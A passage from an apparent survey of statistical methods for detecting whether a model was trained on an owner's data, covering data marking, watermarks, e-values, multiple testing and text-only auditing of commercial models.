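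Huang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images, marking 10% of the training images and limiting the false positive rate to 5%. The test detected training on the marked images in all 20 runs on each set, and marking reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the developer used none of the published images, the test produced no false positives in 20 runs. That result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 14%, so the theorem is better evidence than the experiment that the rate stays within the 5% limit.

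They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on sets of 10,000 sentences, 1,000 of them marked. After one pass over the data, they detected the use of the marked sentences in all 20 runs on each of three datasets. They detected nothing in the original model, which presumably had not seen those paraphrases.

Their version of the test is sequential, so the owner can stop querying once the evidence is strong enough. This saves queries on large collections but can greatly reduce power on small ones. With 50 items and their settings, the condition in their theorem requires at least 40 wins, while the exact binomial test at the 5% level requires 32. If the published version wins 70% of the time, the binomial test detects the use 86% of the time, but the chance of reaching 40 wins is only 8%. An owner with a few dozen items should therefore query all of them and use the binomial test.

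### Many versions of each item

Tossing a coin to choose between two versions of each item gives little information per item. An owner with three files can't get a p-value below 1/8 this way, even if the published version wins every comparison. In *RepoMark*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) get more information from small software repositories by preparing 100 versions of each mark.

Their marks are the names of local variables, which a programmer can change without affecting what the code does. The procedure has four steps:

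1. Find a variable whose name a separate code model considers surprising at its first appearance.
2. Collect 100 names that the code model considers about equally likely at that point.
3. Draw one of the 100 names at random, use it throughout the file and publish the file.
4. When a suspect model appears, rank the published name among the 100 by the model's loss, with rank 1 for the lowest loss, and add up the ranks of all the marks.

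If the developer did not use the repository, each rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The ranks are independent, even for several marks in one file, because each name's loss at its first appearance depends only on the text before it. The auditor can therefore calculate the exact distribution of the sum. For $n$ marks with $m$ versions each, the probability of a sum $s$ is the coefficient of $z^s$ in

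$$\left(\frac{z + z^2 + \dots + z^m}{m}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose three marks have ranks 8, 15 and 22, for a sum of 45. Of the million equally likely combinations of three ranks, 14,190 have a sum of 45 or less, so the p-value is about 0.014. This is much stronger evidence than three wins out of three with two versions of each mark, which would give a p-value of 0.125, even though none of the three marks ranked first.

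Qu and colleagues trained small code models for two passes over collections of public repositories, 1% of which they had marked. On one collection, with the false positive rate limited to 5%, they detected 92.4% of the marked repositories, compared with 53.8% when each mark had only two versions. At a 1% limit, the figures were 84.9% and 39.4%. Most of the gain from adding versions came from the first 20. They also detected larger repositories more often, from about 74% of those with 10 files to 100% of those with 50 or more.

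An owner with marked items can also list the ones that the developer used. An item's rank divided by its number of versions is a p-value. Since the owner's draws are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate without a calibration set. But the number of versions limits how small a p-value can be, as the number of calibration documents did before. Listing just one file out of 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 10% requires at least 10,000 versions of that file, and a single file may affect the model too weakly to rank near the top.

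Huang and colleagues, Qu and colleagues, and Bouaziz and colleagues use "FDR" to mean the *false detection rate*, which is the false positive rate of a test, not the false discovery rate of a list.

### Paraphrases and watermarked text

Prose has no variables to rename, so journalists and novelists can publish a paraphrase instead. KTD, the list method that replaced the calibration set with paraphrases, failed partly because it compared human originals with machine rewrites. In a marking scheme, the published text is a machine paraphrase too, so it has the same style as the versions the owner keeps.

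STAMP, by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), works in this way. *Perturb Your Data*, by Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), describes how the owner rewrites each document several times with different secret keys, publishes one rewrite and later compares its perplexity with that of the private ones. The lemma applies if the owner draws the public version at random and compares the perplexities by rank. In Shetty and colleagues' tests on four datasets, STAMP detected the use of two at the 5% level. It also gave a p-value of 0.03 for one dataset that the model had not seen, which could happen by chance in four tests.

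Shetty and colleagues propose an alternative, SPECTRA, which is more sensitive but lacks the guarantee. It generates ten paraphrases of each document and scores them with a separate model that has not seen the data. It then chooses one, favoring those with scores close to the original's, so the choice is not uniform. To audit a suspect model, SPECTRA divides each paraphrase's score by the original's, then uses a t-test to compare these ratios with those from the scoring model. The null hypothesis is that the average ratio is the same for both models.

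Two models can have different average ratios for reasons unrelated to the marked data, such as their size or their other training data. The results suggest that this happened. On four datasets that the suspect model had not seen, SPECTRA's p-values were 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. If the p-values were valid and the tests independent, three or more of the four would be 0.02 or less only about 3 times in 100,000. The tests weren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

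To avoid false accusations, Shetty and colleagues require a p-value below $10^{-4}$. This worked well in their experiments, which continued training a small language model on 5 billion tokens, including 500 marked documents of at most 512 tokens each from every dataset. The datasets' p-values ranged from about $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-60}$. But the threshold is a rule of thumb. If the difference behind the p-value of 0.003 is real, testing 2,000 documents instead of 500 would reduce the p-value to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and the auditor would falsely accuse the developer.

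Choosing the paraphrases at random is not enough to fix this. Shetty and colleagues also ran the same t-test with randomly selected paraphrases and got a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Wikipedia text that the suspect model had not been trained on. The guarantee holds only if the test uses the random choice itself, by comparing the published paraphrase with the unpublished ones on the suspect model alone.

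The random choice can also be a secret key that affects the wording of a whole text. A common watermark for machine-written text uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the generator favor green ones. A model trained on such text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens, and the auditor can look for this bias in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues report that this works even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

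In one illustration, a passage contains 28 green tokens when chance would produce about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is $7 \times 10^{-14}$. Such calculations treat tokens as independent, although a repeated phrase repeats its green tokens. To avoid this assumption, the auditor could count the green tokens again under 999 other random keys and rank the real key's count among the results.

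In the illustration, the prompt is the opening of the watermarked passage, so a model that only imitates its prompt might favor green tokens without having trained on the passage. The auditor should therefore use prompts that do not depend on the key.

### Backdoor watermarks and the missing step

Some older methods for marking datasets also report p-values but have no comparable guarantee. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) borrows a technique from attacks on image classifiers. The dataset's owner adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some images and changes their labels to a target class. A model trained on the dataset learns to predict the target class for any image containing the trigger.

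To check a suspect model, the owner takes images from other classes and compares the predicted probability of the target class with the trigger ($P_w$) and without it ($P_b$). A t-test on the pairs examines the null hypothesis

$$H_0: P_w = P_b + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a margin that the owner chooses. If the test shows that the trigger raises the probability by more than $\tau$, Li and colleagues conclude that the developer trained on the dataset.

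The t-test can show that this model responds to the trigger. Showing that the model trained on the dataset would also require knowing how models that never trained on it respond. For example, a yellow square might make a classifier somewhat more likely to predict "road sign" even if it never trained on the dataset. The error probability is an average over test images, with the trigger and the model fixed, so testing more images would only make that response more statistically significant.

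The margin is supposed to allow for such responses, but the owner has no rule for setting it. Huang and colleagues tested a related backdoor method at two thresholds. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 images marked, it detected 2 of 20 uses at a threshold of 0.25 and 15 of 20 at 0.20. Neither threshold comes with a bound on false accusations.

A similar method by Wenger and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They blend a distinctive image, or mark, into a user's photographs, then test whether it shifts a model's predictions more than other images do. They reported no false positives, but *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) found that this evaluation had counted a false positive only when an unused mark shifted the predictions more than the mark used in training, which rarely happens. When Chen and Pattabiraman compared unused marks with each other, the false positive rate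 was about 36%.

Chen and Pattabiraman then tightened the significance level from 0.1 to $10^{-8}$. The false positive rate fell to 1.9%, still almost two million times the nominal level, and the share of real uses detected fell from 99.6% to 86.4%.

Drawing the trigger at random could repair these methods. If the owner draws it from 1,000 similar patterns before publication, the auditor can measure the suspect model's response to all 1,000 and rank the real trigger among them. A model that was not trained on the data may still respond to some of the patterns, but the owner is unlikely to have drawn one of the ten with the strongest responses.

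### How much of the data needs a mark

The guarantee against false accusations holds for any amount of marked data, but power depends on the amount. The table shows the share of runs in which the paired method detected the use of marked images when the model returned only labels. The figures for 1% and above come from Huang and colleagues, and the last figure comes from Chen and Pattabiraman.

| Marked share of the training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
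| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 2% | 55% | 100% |
| 1% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.1% | Not tested | 5% |

Chen and Pattabiraman found that when the model returned its full confidence scores, detection on CIFAR-100 fell from 100% with 1% of the images marked to 20% with 0.1% marked. The 5% detection rate when the model returned only labels is no higher than the false positive rate the test allows. With 0.1% marked, these datasets contain only a few dozen marked images, so the sequential test's strict threshold may explain part of the fall.

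These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to large language models, where even a major publisher's archive may be well below 0.1% of the training data. Qu and colleagues tested each repository separately and detected most of them, even though each was a tiny part of a collection of more than 400,000. *Winter Soldier* and SPECTRA also detected marks in a few thousandths of a percent of the training tokens or less. The number of marks and the strength of the trace each one leaves seem to matter more than the share of the data that is marked. But all these experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and some trained on the marked data more than once.

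Owners can strengthen the trace with more visible marks. Chen and Pattabiraman blend random colored stripes and noise into a user's images. They detected every use, with no measured false positives, when at most 0.1% of the training images were marked. However, their test sets its threshold using known non-members, so it depends on the comparability assumption that random marking is supposed to avoid. An owner who drew the stripes at random could instead rank them against unused stripes.

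### What marking costs

Marking does not work for data that is already public. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, and it applies to every design in this section. An author can mark a new edition of an old book, but the test will detect only training on that edition, not on unmarked copies.

The owner also has to accept a change to the work. A hidden string or a renamed variable is usually harmless, but paraphrasing is more intrusive. Four evaluators rated 54 of SPECTRA's paraphrases on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for meaning in 98% of the documents and for tone in 96%, but for structure in only 74%. Conversations from the discussion site Hacker News received the lowest ratings. Paraphrasing might be acceptable for a technical archive, but not for poems or court transcripts.

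Ordinary data cleaning can remove marks even if the developer isn't looking for them. Developers often remove repeated text, which could easily include a string that appears on thousands of an owner's pages. The owner could use a different string on every page, but then each string appears only once in the training data and the model may barely learn it. A crawler that keeps only the visible text of a page will also discard a hidden string. Qu and colleagues argue that random characters in code comments are conspicuous and easy to remove, which is one reason they rename variables instead. Removing marks, whether deliberately or not, lowers the power of the test but does not invalidate an accusation, because a model trained without the marks is still independent of the draw.

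Finally, the owner has to keep the unpublished versions secret, possibly for years, but testing a model through a commercial service means sending them to the developer, who could add them to the training data of a later model. Training on both the published and unpublished versions would shrink the difference that the test relies on. An owner who expects to audit the same developer again could hold back some of the marked items from the first audit.

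## Repeated tests, early stopping and many models

The p-values described so far are valid for a single test that the auditor plans in advance and runs once. In practice, auditors look at results as they come in, try several scores, and test again when the developer releases a new model. Each of these gives them another chance to make a false accusation.

Suppose a publisher tests 100 models, none of which used its archive, with independent tests at the 1% level. It should expect one false accusation, and the probability of at least one is

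$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Each of the 100 tests is valid, but a publisher who reports only the one that produced an accusation presents a likely outcome of the search as a one-in-a-hundred event.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Suppose an owner has 1,000 marked pairs and counts wins for the published versions. The owner computes a binomial p-value after every 100 pairs and stops as soon as the p-value is 5% or lower. If the developer used none of the data, each of the ten checks has at most a 5% chance of producing a false accusation, but the chance that at least one of them does is roughly 16%.

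More frequent checks raise the false-positive rate further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who checks the p-value continuously and can always collect more data is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. An owner has a limited number of marked items, so a false rejection is not certain, but the false-positive rate can still be several times the nominal rate.

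Despite warnings, researchers in other fields still check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this. The paper argues that statisticians should give researchers tools that allow for the practice, and the main tool is the e-value.

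### Evidence as winnings from fair bets

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 or more has a probability of at most 1/20 under the null hypothesis, since otherwise the expected value would exceed 1.

One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with 1 unit of play money and stakes 20% of the current total on the published version winning the next comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the developer didn't use the data, each comparison is a fair coin toss, and the average multiplier is $(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1$. After $t$ comparisons with $w$ wins, the auditor has

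$$M_t = 1.2^{\,w} \times 0.8^{\,t-w}.$$

The auditor's wealth is about 7.5 after 60 wins in the first 100 comparisons, and about 56 after 120 wins in 200. After exactly 100 wins in 200, the number expected from a fair coin, it is less than 0.02.

The auditor can check this total after every comparison because of *Ville's inequality*, which states that under the null hypothesis

$$\Pr\left[M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right] \le \alpha.$$

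At the 5% level, the auditor can accuse the developer as soon as the money reaches 20, because fair bets would get it there at most one time in twenty. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and quits on reaching 20 or running out of comparisons has an average final total of 1, since no rule for quitting changes the average when every bet is fair. If the gambler reached 20 more than one time in twenty, those successes alone would bring the average above 1.

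The same argument covers any other stopping rule. In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) use Ville's inequality to detect watermarked text one token at a time. Their examples of permitted rules include stopping after 1,000 tokens and stopping when the evidence falls below 0.1.

An auditor who bets can stop at any time, but gets weaker evidence from the same comparisons. With exactly 100 comparisons planned in advance, 60 wins give an owner a binomial p-value of 0.028, enough to reject at the 5% level. The bettor's total after the same 60 wins is 7.5, below the 20 needed to reject at that level, so the bettor has to continue. After 120 wins in 200, the binomial p-value is about 0.003. The bettor can report 1 divided by the highest total so far, which is at most about 0.018 and is valid at any stopping time.

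The best stake depends on how often the published version wins. If it wins 60% of the time, a 20% stake is best, and the money takes roughly 150 comparisons to reach 20. If it wins only 55% of the time, a 20% stake produces essentially no long-run growth, while a 10% stake reaches 20 after about 600 comparisons. An auditor who doesn't know the win rate can put half the money on each stake size. After 120 wins in 200 comparisons, the half staked at 20% has grown to about 56 times its starting value and the half staked at 10% to about 20 times, so the total is about 38 times the starting money. The auditor may also change the stake along the way, as long as each stake depends only on earlier comparisons, but staking everything would be a mistake because one loss would end the audit.

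Each bet needs its own coin toss, and the owner tossed only one coin for each pair. Querying the same pair again may reduce noise in the scores, but the auditor still can't bet on it twice.

### The sequential test for marked data

Huang and colleagues apply Ville's inequality differently in their test for paired marks. Instead of betting on each comparison, they estimate how many wins the owner would get by querying all $N$ pairs. With the model and marks fixed, this total, $N'$, is a fixed number. The test works as follows:

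1. Set a threshold $T$ for the total number of wins.
2. Draw an unqueried pair at random. For images, query the model with 16 randomly altered copies of each version, average the outputs for each version, and record whether the published version scores higher.
3. Use all the results so far to compute a range $[L_t, U_t]$ for $N'$.
4. If $L_t \ge T$, stop and conclude that the developer used the data. Otherwise, draw another pair. If the pairs run out, make no accusation.

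The range in step 3 has to allow for the pairs that the owner hasn't queried. If the total is $N'$, the probability of seeing $w$ wins in the first $t$ pairs is

$$\frac{\binom{N'}{w}\binom{N-N'}{t-w}}{\binom{N}{t}}.$$

The method gives every possible total a starting weight and updates the weights with this formula by Bayes' rule. It keeps each total whose weight is still more than $\alpha$ times its starting weight. For the true total, the starting weight divided by the current weight behaves like the gambler's money, with an average of 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which would make the method drop the true total from the range, is at most $\alpha$.

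A false accusation can therefore happen either because the range misses the true total at some point or because the owner's coin tosses were lucky enough for $N'$ to reach $T$. Huang and colleagues allow a 2.5% chance of each, for a total of 5%. With 5,000 pairs, their formula sets $T$ at 2,638 wins, or 52.8% of the pairs.

The savings depended heavily on the model. The table shows the average number of pairs the test needed for image classifiers trained on marked data. In the third column, the owner saw confidence scores and knew the correct labels. In the last column, the owner saw only the predicted label and didn't know the correct one.

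| Images | Marked pairs | Pairs needed, most information | Pairs needed, least information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 2,325 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 95 | 300 |
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 140 | 670 |

Each pair takes 32 queries, so these audits used about 3,000 to 74,000 queries. At the $1.50 per 1,000 images that Huang and colleagues quote, those queries cost about $5 to $112. Early stopping saved less on models that learn general image features without labels, where the test needed 71% to 78% of the pairs.

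Huang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, extends the test to $n$ versions of each item. As in RepoMark, the evidence is the sum of the published versions' ranks, but the owner estimates that sum from a random sample of the unpublished versions. Simple even-odds betting wouldn't work here because successive comparisons involve the same published version. Under the null hypothesis, a published version that has outranked one unpublished version has a 2/3 chance of outranking the next.

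The thesis also replaces the approximate formula for the threshold with the exact distribution of the sum. For 5,000 pairs, this lowers the threshold from 2,638 wins to 2,570. The gain is much larger for small collections. With 50 pairs, the threshold falls from 40 wins to 33, which raises the detection rate at a 70% win rate from 8% to 78%.

With 1,000 versions of a single CIFAR-100 image, Huang detected the image's use in training 28.2% of the time at a 5% limit on false accusations, 11.6% at 1% and 3.1% at 0.2%. When Huang trained classifiers without the audited images, the measured false positive rates were below the limits. In the successful audits, early stopping saved about half of the comparisons at the 5% limit and about a tenth at 1%. It saved none at 0.2%, because the auditor can't know that a version ranks first among 1,000 without checking them all.

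The theorem requires the number of marked items to be fixed in advance, so an owner who gets an inconclusive result and then publishes more marked items can't add them to the same test. A betting test lets the owner continue with the new coin tosses.

Some audits that stop early have no theorem covering their stopping rule. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, treat their stopping thresholds as working rules and claim no exact guarantee for them. Their audits concern discrimination, but any sequential audit of training data raises the same question of which result covers its stopping rule.

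### Trying several scores

The simplest protection is to fix the analysis in advance, including the score, the items, the stopping rule and the models to test. The order of queries also matters in a sequential test, because an owner could try many random orders and report one in which the evidence crossed the threshold early. Huang recommends deriving the order from a cryptographic hash of the marks the owner deposited before publication, so the owner can't choose the order.

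If the auditor still wants to use several scores or test several models, the available corrections control different errors and require different conditions:

| Correction | What it controls or tests | When it is valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni: divide the level by the number of tests | Probability of any false accusation | Always, if each p-value is valid |
| Benjamini–Hochberg on p-values | Expected share of false accusations on a list | Independent tests, or suitable positive dependence |
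| Average the e-values | Whether at least one null hypothesis is false | Always, if the auditor fixes the weights in advance |
| Multiply the e-values | Whether at least one null hypothesis is false | If each e-value has an average of at most 1 given the earlier ones |

With five scores and a 5% level, the Bonferroni correction tests each score at 1%. If three scores give e-values of 60, 3 and 0.5 on the same marks, their average of about 21 is enough to reject at the 5% level, but reporting only the 60 would be invalid.

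Multiplying these e-values would also be invalid, because all three scores rely on the same coin tosses. In the extreme case of three identical scores, each win would contribute a factor of $1.2^3 = 1.728$ and each loss a factor of $0.8^3 = 0.512$. For an innocent developer, the average factor would then be 1.12 instead of 1, and the expected product over 100 comparisons would be more than 80,000.

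An auditor who bets can also switch scores during the audit, and may choose before each new pair the score that has done best on earlier pairs. The next coin toss is independent of those results, so the bet is still fair.

### New versions of the same model

A developer may release new versions for years, and the owner can't know how many there will be. The owner can still apply the Bonferroni idea by giving the $k$th version a level of

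$$\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

These levels add up to at most $\alpha$ however many versions appear. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the first version gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, so later tests need much stronger evidence.

If the owner uses fresh marked items for each version, they can multiply the e-values instead of averaging them. The product tests the hypothesis that the developer used the marked data for none of the versions, and it lets weak evidence accumulate. Ten e-values of 2 have a product of 1,024 but an average of 2. The average is better when one version provides all the evidence. If one e-value is 1,000 and the other nine are 0.1, the average is about 100 and the product is 0.000001. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work on combining sequential tests by multiplication and by other "merging functions", and notes that nobody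 has established explicit bounds on how long tests using these other functions take to reject.

A later version built from an earlier model's weights may inherit that model's trace of the data, so a rejection for the later version doesn't prove that the developer used the data again.

The model can also change during an audit without the auditor noticing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines the documentation of five AI providers and a hosting platform, checking, among other things, for a different model returned under the same name. Such a change would invalidate a conformal p-value if the auditor scored the calibration documents on the old model and the suspect document on the new one.

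Betting on paired marks can remain valid when the model changes during the audit. Each comparison is still a fair coin toss if none of the models depends on the marks, even if the two versions in a pair go to different models. But the auditor must choose the order of the queries independently of which version the owner published. If the published version always went first, a change in the model could systematically favor it. A rejection shows that at least one of the models depends on the marks, but not which one.

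### Many models and one set of marks

A publisher that tests 100 models and applies the Bonferroni correction at the 5% level needs a p-value of at most 0.0005 for each model it accuses. If it instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.001 to accuse one model, or five p-values of at most 0.005 to accuse five.

A publisher usually reuses the same marks for every model. Models trained on similar web data may be biased toward the same wording or image pattern. If the publisher's coin tosses happened to select those versions, the tests will at once flag many models that were not trained on the marked data.

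Suppose 100 models that were not trained on the audited data always rank the same version of every pair higher. A test at the 1% level then flags either none of them or all 100. The expected number of false positives is still one, but the probability of at least one is at most 1%, compared with 63% if the tests were independent. When an error occurs, it affects every developer, and the agreement between the 100 results looks like strong confirmation.

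Reusing a calibration set causes the same problem, because an unlucky set raises the real false positive rate. If its documents are unusually easy for language models to tell apart from the suspects' kind of text, the same bad luck can affect every model, so testing more models doesn't average it out.

Bonferroni remains valid under this dependence, but Benjamini–Hochberg may not, because two models can also have opposite preferences, which makes their errors negatively related. Its error bound can then grow by a factor of up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, or about 5.2 for $m = 100$ models. The publisher can divide the target rate by this factor or use e-values instead of p-values.

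With e-values, the publisher finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th highest e-value is at least $m/(kq)$ and accuses the $k$ developers with the highest e-values. For 100 models and a false discovery rate $q$ of 10%, a single accusation requires an e-value of at least 1,000, and five accusations require at least 200 each. Each innocent developer among the $k$ accused adds $1/k$ to the share of accusations that are false. The threshold makes this at most $q/m$ times the developer's e-value. An innocent developer's e-value averages at most 1, so the expected contribution is at most $q/m$. Summed over all $m$ developers, the expected share of false accusations is at most $q$, whatever the dependence between the models.

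Using fresh marks for each model would make the errors independent but leave fewer items for each test. A compromise is to screen all the models with half of the marks and retest only the suspicious ones with the other half. The publisher then has to correct only for the number of retests, but splitting the marks can reduce power. Suppose one of 100 models used the data, and the published versions win 55% of its comparisons. A Bonferroni-corrected test on 1,000 pairs detects the use about 44% of the time. Screening at the 5% level with 500 pairs, then retesting about six models with the other 500, detects it only about 30% of the time.

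## Auditing a service that returns only text

Perplexity, Min-K% and most other membership scores require the probability that a model assigns to each token of a submitted text. Many commercial services don't return these probabilities.

### What the main services return

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the interface for calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one answer per request. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at 0 a model always picks the most likely token. An auditor of these models can therefore get different answers to the same prompt.

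The evidence for OpenAI comes from posts on its developer forum. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post from January 2026, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned them when the user turned reasoning off. These were probabilities for the text the model wrote, whereas perplexity requires probabilities for the text the auditor submits. Both posts concern models older than GPT-6, so they don't show what OpenAI's newest models return.

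In the Google forum post *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 rejected a request for log probabilities made through an OpenAI-compatible interface. Google's own interface and its newer models may differ. An auditor has to check the exact model and interface, and should have a plan that works with text alone.

### What the auditor loses

An audit can still be valid when the service withholds probabilities. The guarantees from exchangeable documents and from random marking hold for any score fixed in advance, including the number of quiz questions a model answers correctly. The model's answers can vary randomly if every document gets the same prompts and the same number of tries.

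Estimating scores from text reduces the test's power. Suppose training raises a score by one standard deviation, so that a test at the 1% level detects about 9% of members. If the estimation adds random noise with the same variance as the score, the test detects only about 5%, while the false positive rate stays at 1%. A test on a whole collection would need twice as many documents to make up for the noise.

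### Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling

The direct substitute for a token probability is a frequency. The auditor submits the opening of a passage many times and counts how often the model continues it with the original words. If the continuation has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An auditor needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation whose probability is 1 in 1,000. Most passages are far less likely. Suppose training raises the probability of a 50-token continuation from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-12}$. Token probabilities would reveal this change in a single query, but an auditor who samples 10,000 continuations will almost certainly never see that continuation at either probability.

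Probabilities are easier to estimate for shorter targets. With 400 samples, the auditor can estimate a 5% probability for the next word with a standard error of about one percentage point. Doing this for every word of a 100-word passage takes 40,000 requests, which is expensive for one passage and prohibitively so for an archive.

### Multiple-choice questions

An auditor can get more information from each answer by asking multiple-choice questions. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows the model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases by Claude 2 and asks which is the original. Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the auditor asks each question in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages give 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct. The auditor then compares this score with those of books published from 2023 onward, which the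 tested models could not have been trained on.

On older books that the developers might have used, ChatGPT answered 72% of the questions correctly and Claude 2.1 answered 73%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same models correctly filled in a missing name 31% and 39% of the time, and correctly completed a passage at most 8% of the time. The 72% is an average quiz score, so it doesn't show how many books an auditor would correctly identify.

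This comparison has the same problem as others across a cutoff date, because the suspect books are older and many are bestsellers that people quote online. Duarte and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that the older originals are easier to recognize, by giving 50 of the questions to ten people, who scored 34% overall and did better on the recent books. But a language model may respond to differences that people miss. The choice of paraphraser also affected the results. Claude's AUC for separating old books from new ones was 0.95 with Claude's paraphrases and 0.88 with ChatGPT's.

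The reported p-values are also too small to trust. For LLaMA-2 70B, the test on 25 older and 25 newer scientific papers gave an AUC of 0.73 and a p-value of about $10^{-12}$. An ordinary rank test on 50 papers with that AUC would give a p-value of about 0.006. The t-test used scores from ten rounds of resampling the same papers, which probably explains the difference.

Single passages carry much less information than whole books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports rerunning the quiz on 600 separate book passages with GPT-3.5. The three detection scores were only 58 to 63 out of 100.

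Marked data would give the quiz an exact error bound. Suppose an owner prepares four machine paraphrases of each of 30 passages and publishes one of each four at random. The auditor shows the model all four versions of each passage in each of the 24 possible orders and records the version it chooses most often, counting ties as misses. If the model does not depend on the draws, each recorded choice matches the published version with probability at most 1/4, however strongly the model favors certain wordings. The probability of 14 or more matches is then at most about 0.008. This calculation must count the 30 passages, not the 720 answers, because the owner made only 30 random draws.

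### Comparing answers with reference models

Fine-tuning datasets often consist of questions and answers. A model trained on such a dataset may give similar answers, but so may a model that was not trained on it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public dataset and asked it the dataset's questions. In the information-retrieval category, 290 of 1,506 answers closely matched the dataset's, but 263 already had before fine-tuning.

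The method therefore compares the suspect model with models whose training the tester controls. It involves an Accuser who owns the dataset, a Responder who runs the suspect model, and a trusted Arbiter who tests the accusation.

1. The Arbiter assembles five pairs of open models. One model in each pair has never trained on the dataset, and the Arbiter fine-tunes the other on it.
2. The Arbiter keeps only the questions for which, in every pair, the fine-tuned model's answer is closer to the dataset's answer by a set margin.
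3. The Arbiter asks the suspect model each remaining question three times. The question counts as positive if, in all five pairs, the suspect's answer is closer to the fine-tuned model's answer by a set margin, and as negative otherwise. The most incriminating of the three answers decides.
4. If positive questions outnumber negative ones, the Arbiter concludes that the Responder used the dataset.

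Zhou and colleagues tested four datasets, each with 20 models that had trained on it and 20 that had not. All 160 verdicts were correct. In a harder test, they split each dataset in half, treated one half as the Accuser's and fine-tuned the innocent models on the other. The method produced no false accusations on two datasets, but it produced 2 among the 20 innocent models on the third and 3 among the 20 on the fourth. Adding reference models corrected three of these five errors but often left fewer than 50 questions to base a verdict on.

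The method has no p-value and no bound on its false positive rate. The margins and the majority rule are design choices, and the method does not establish how often a model that was not trained on the data would produce a majority of positive questions. The perfect score in the first experiment is encouraging, but the second experiment is closer to a real dispute in which a rival trained on similar data from another source.

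An Arbiter could turn the count of positive questions into a conformal p-value by ranking the suspect model's count among those of models known not to have trained on the disputed data. With 20 such models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. The suspect model and the comparison models would have to be exchangeable, but a large commercial model differs in many ways from the small open ones available for comparison. The guarantee would also hold only on average over models, not for each model.

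### Verbatim output as a rank test

Reproducing a long passage word for word is the most persuasive evidence that text output can provide. Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership inference as proof, accept this kind of evidence and explain it as a rank test. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that the auditor tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible continuations. An auditor who gets the model to output the disputed text has shown that it ranks first in $\mathcal{U}$ for at least one prompt. If all the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, then

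$$\mathrm{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

For each prompt, only one continuation can rank first, so a model that wasn't trained on the disputed text ranks it first with probability of about $1/|\mathcal{U}|$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible continuations. Each additional prompt raises the chance of a false positive. With 1,000 prompts and $10^{15}$ plausible continuations, the false positive rate is about $10^{-12}$.

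This resembles the guarantee for marked data, except that the author chose the words rather than drawing them at random, so their equal plausibility is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption a simplification and leave the exact definition of $\mathcal{U}$ open.

The formula shows why the usual rules for extraction experiments call for long texts with unpredictable wording. Such texts have many plausible alternatives, so $\mathcal{U}$ is large. By contrast, "5 6 7 8" is by far the most plausible continuation of "1 2 3 4", so a model that produces it gives no evidence that the sequence was in its training data.

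The prompt also must not supply the answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both kinds equally often. An extensive search for prompts can also supply the answer, though less obviously. Using an existing search method, they made Llama 2 13B output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training.

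### How fast coincidence becomes unlikely

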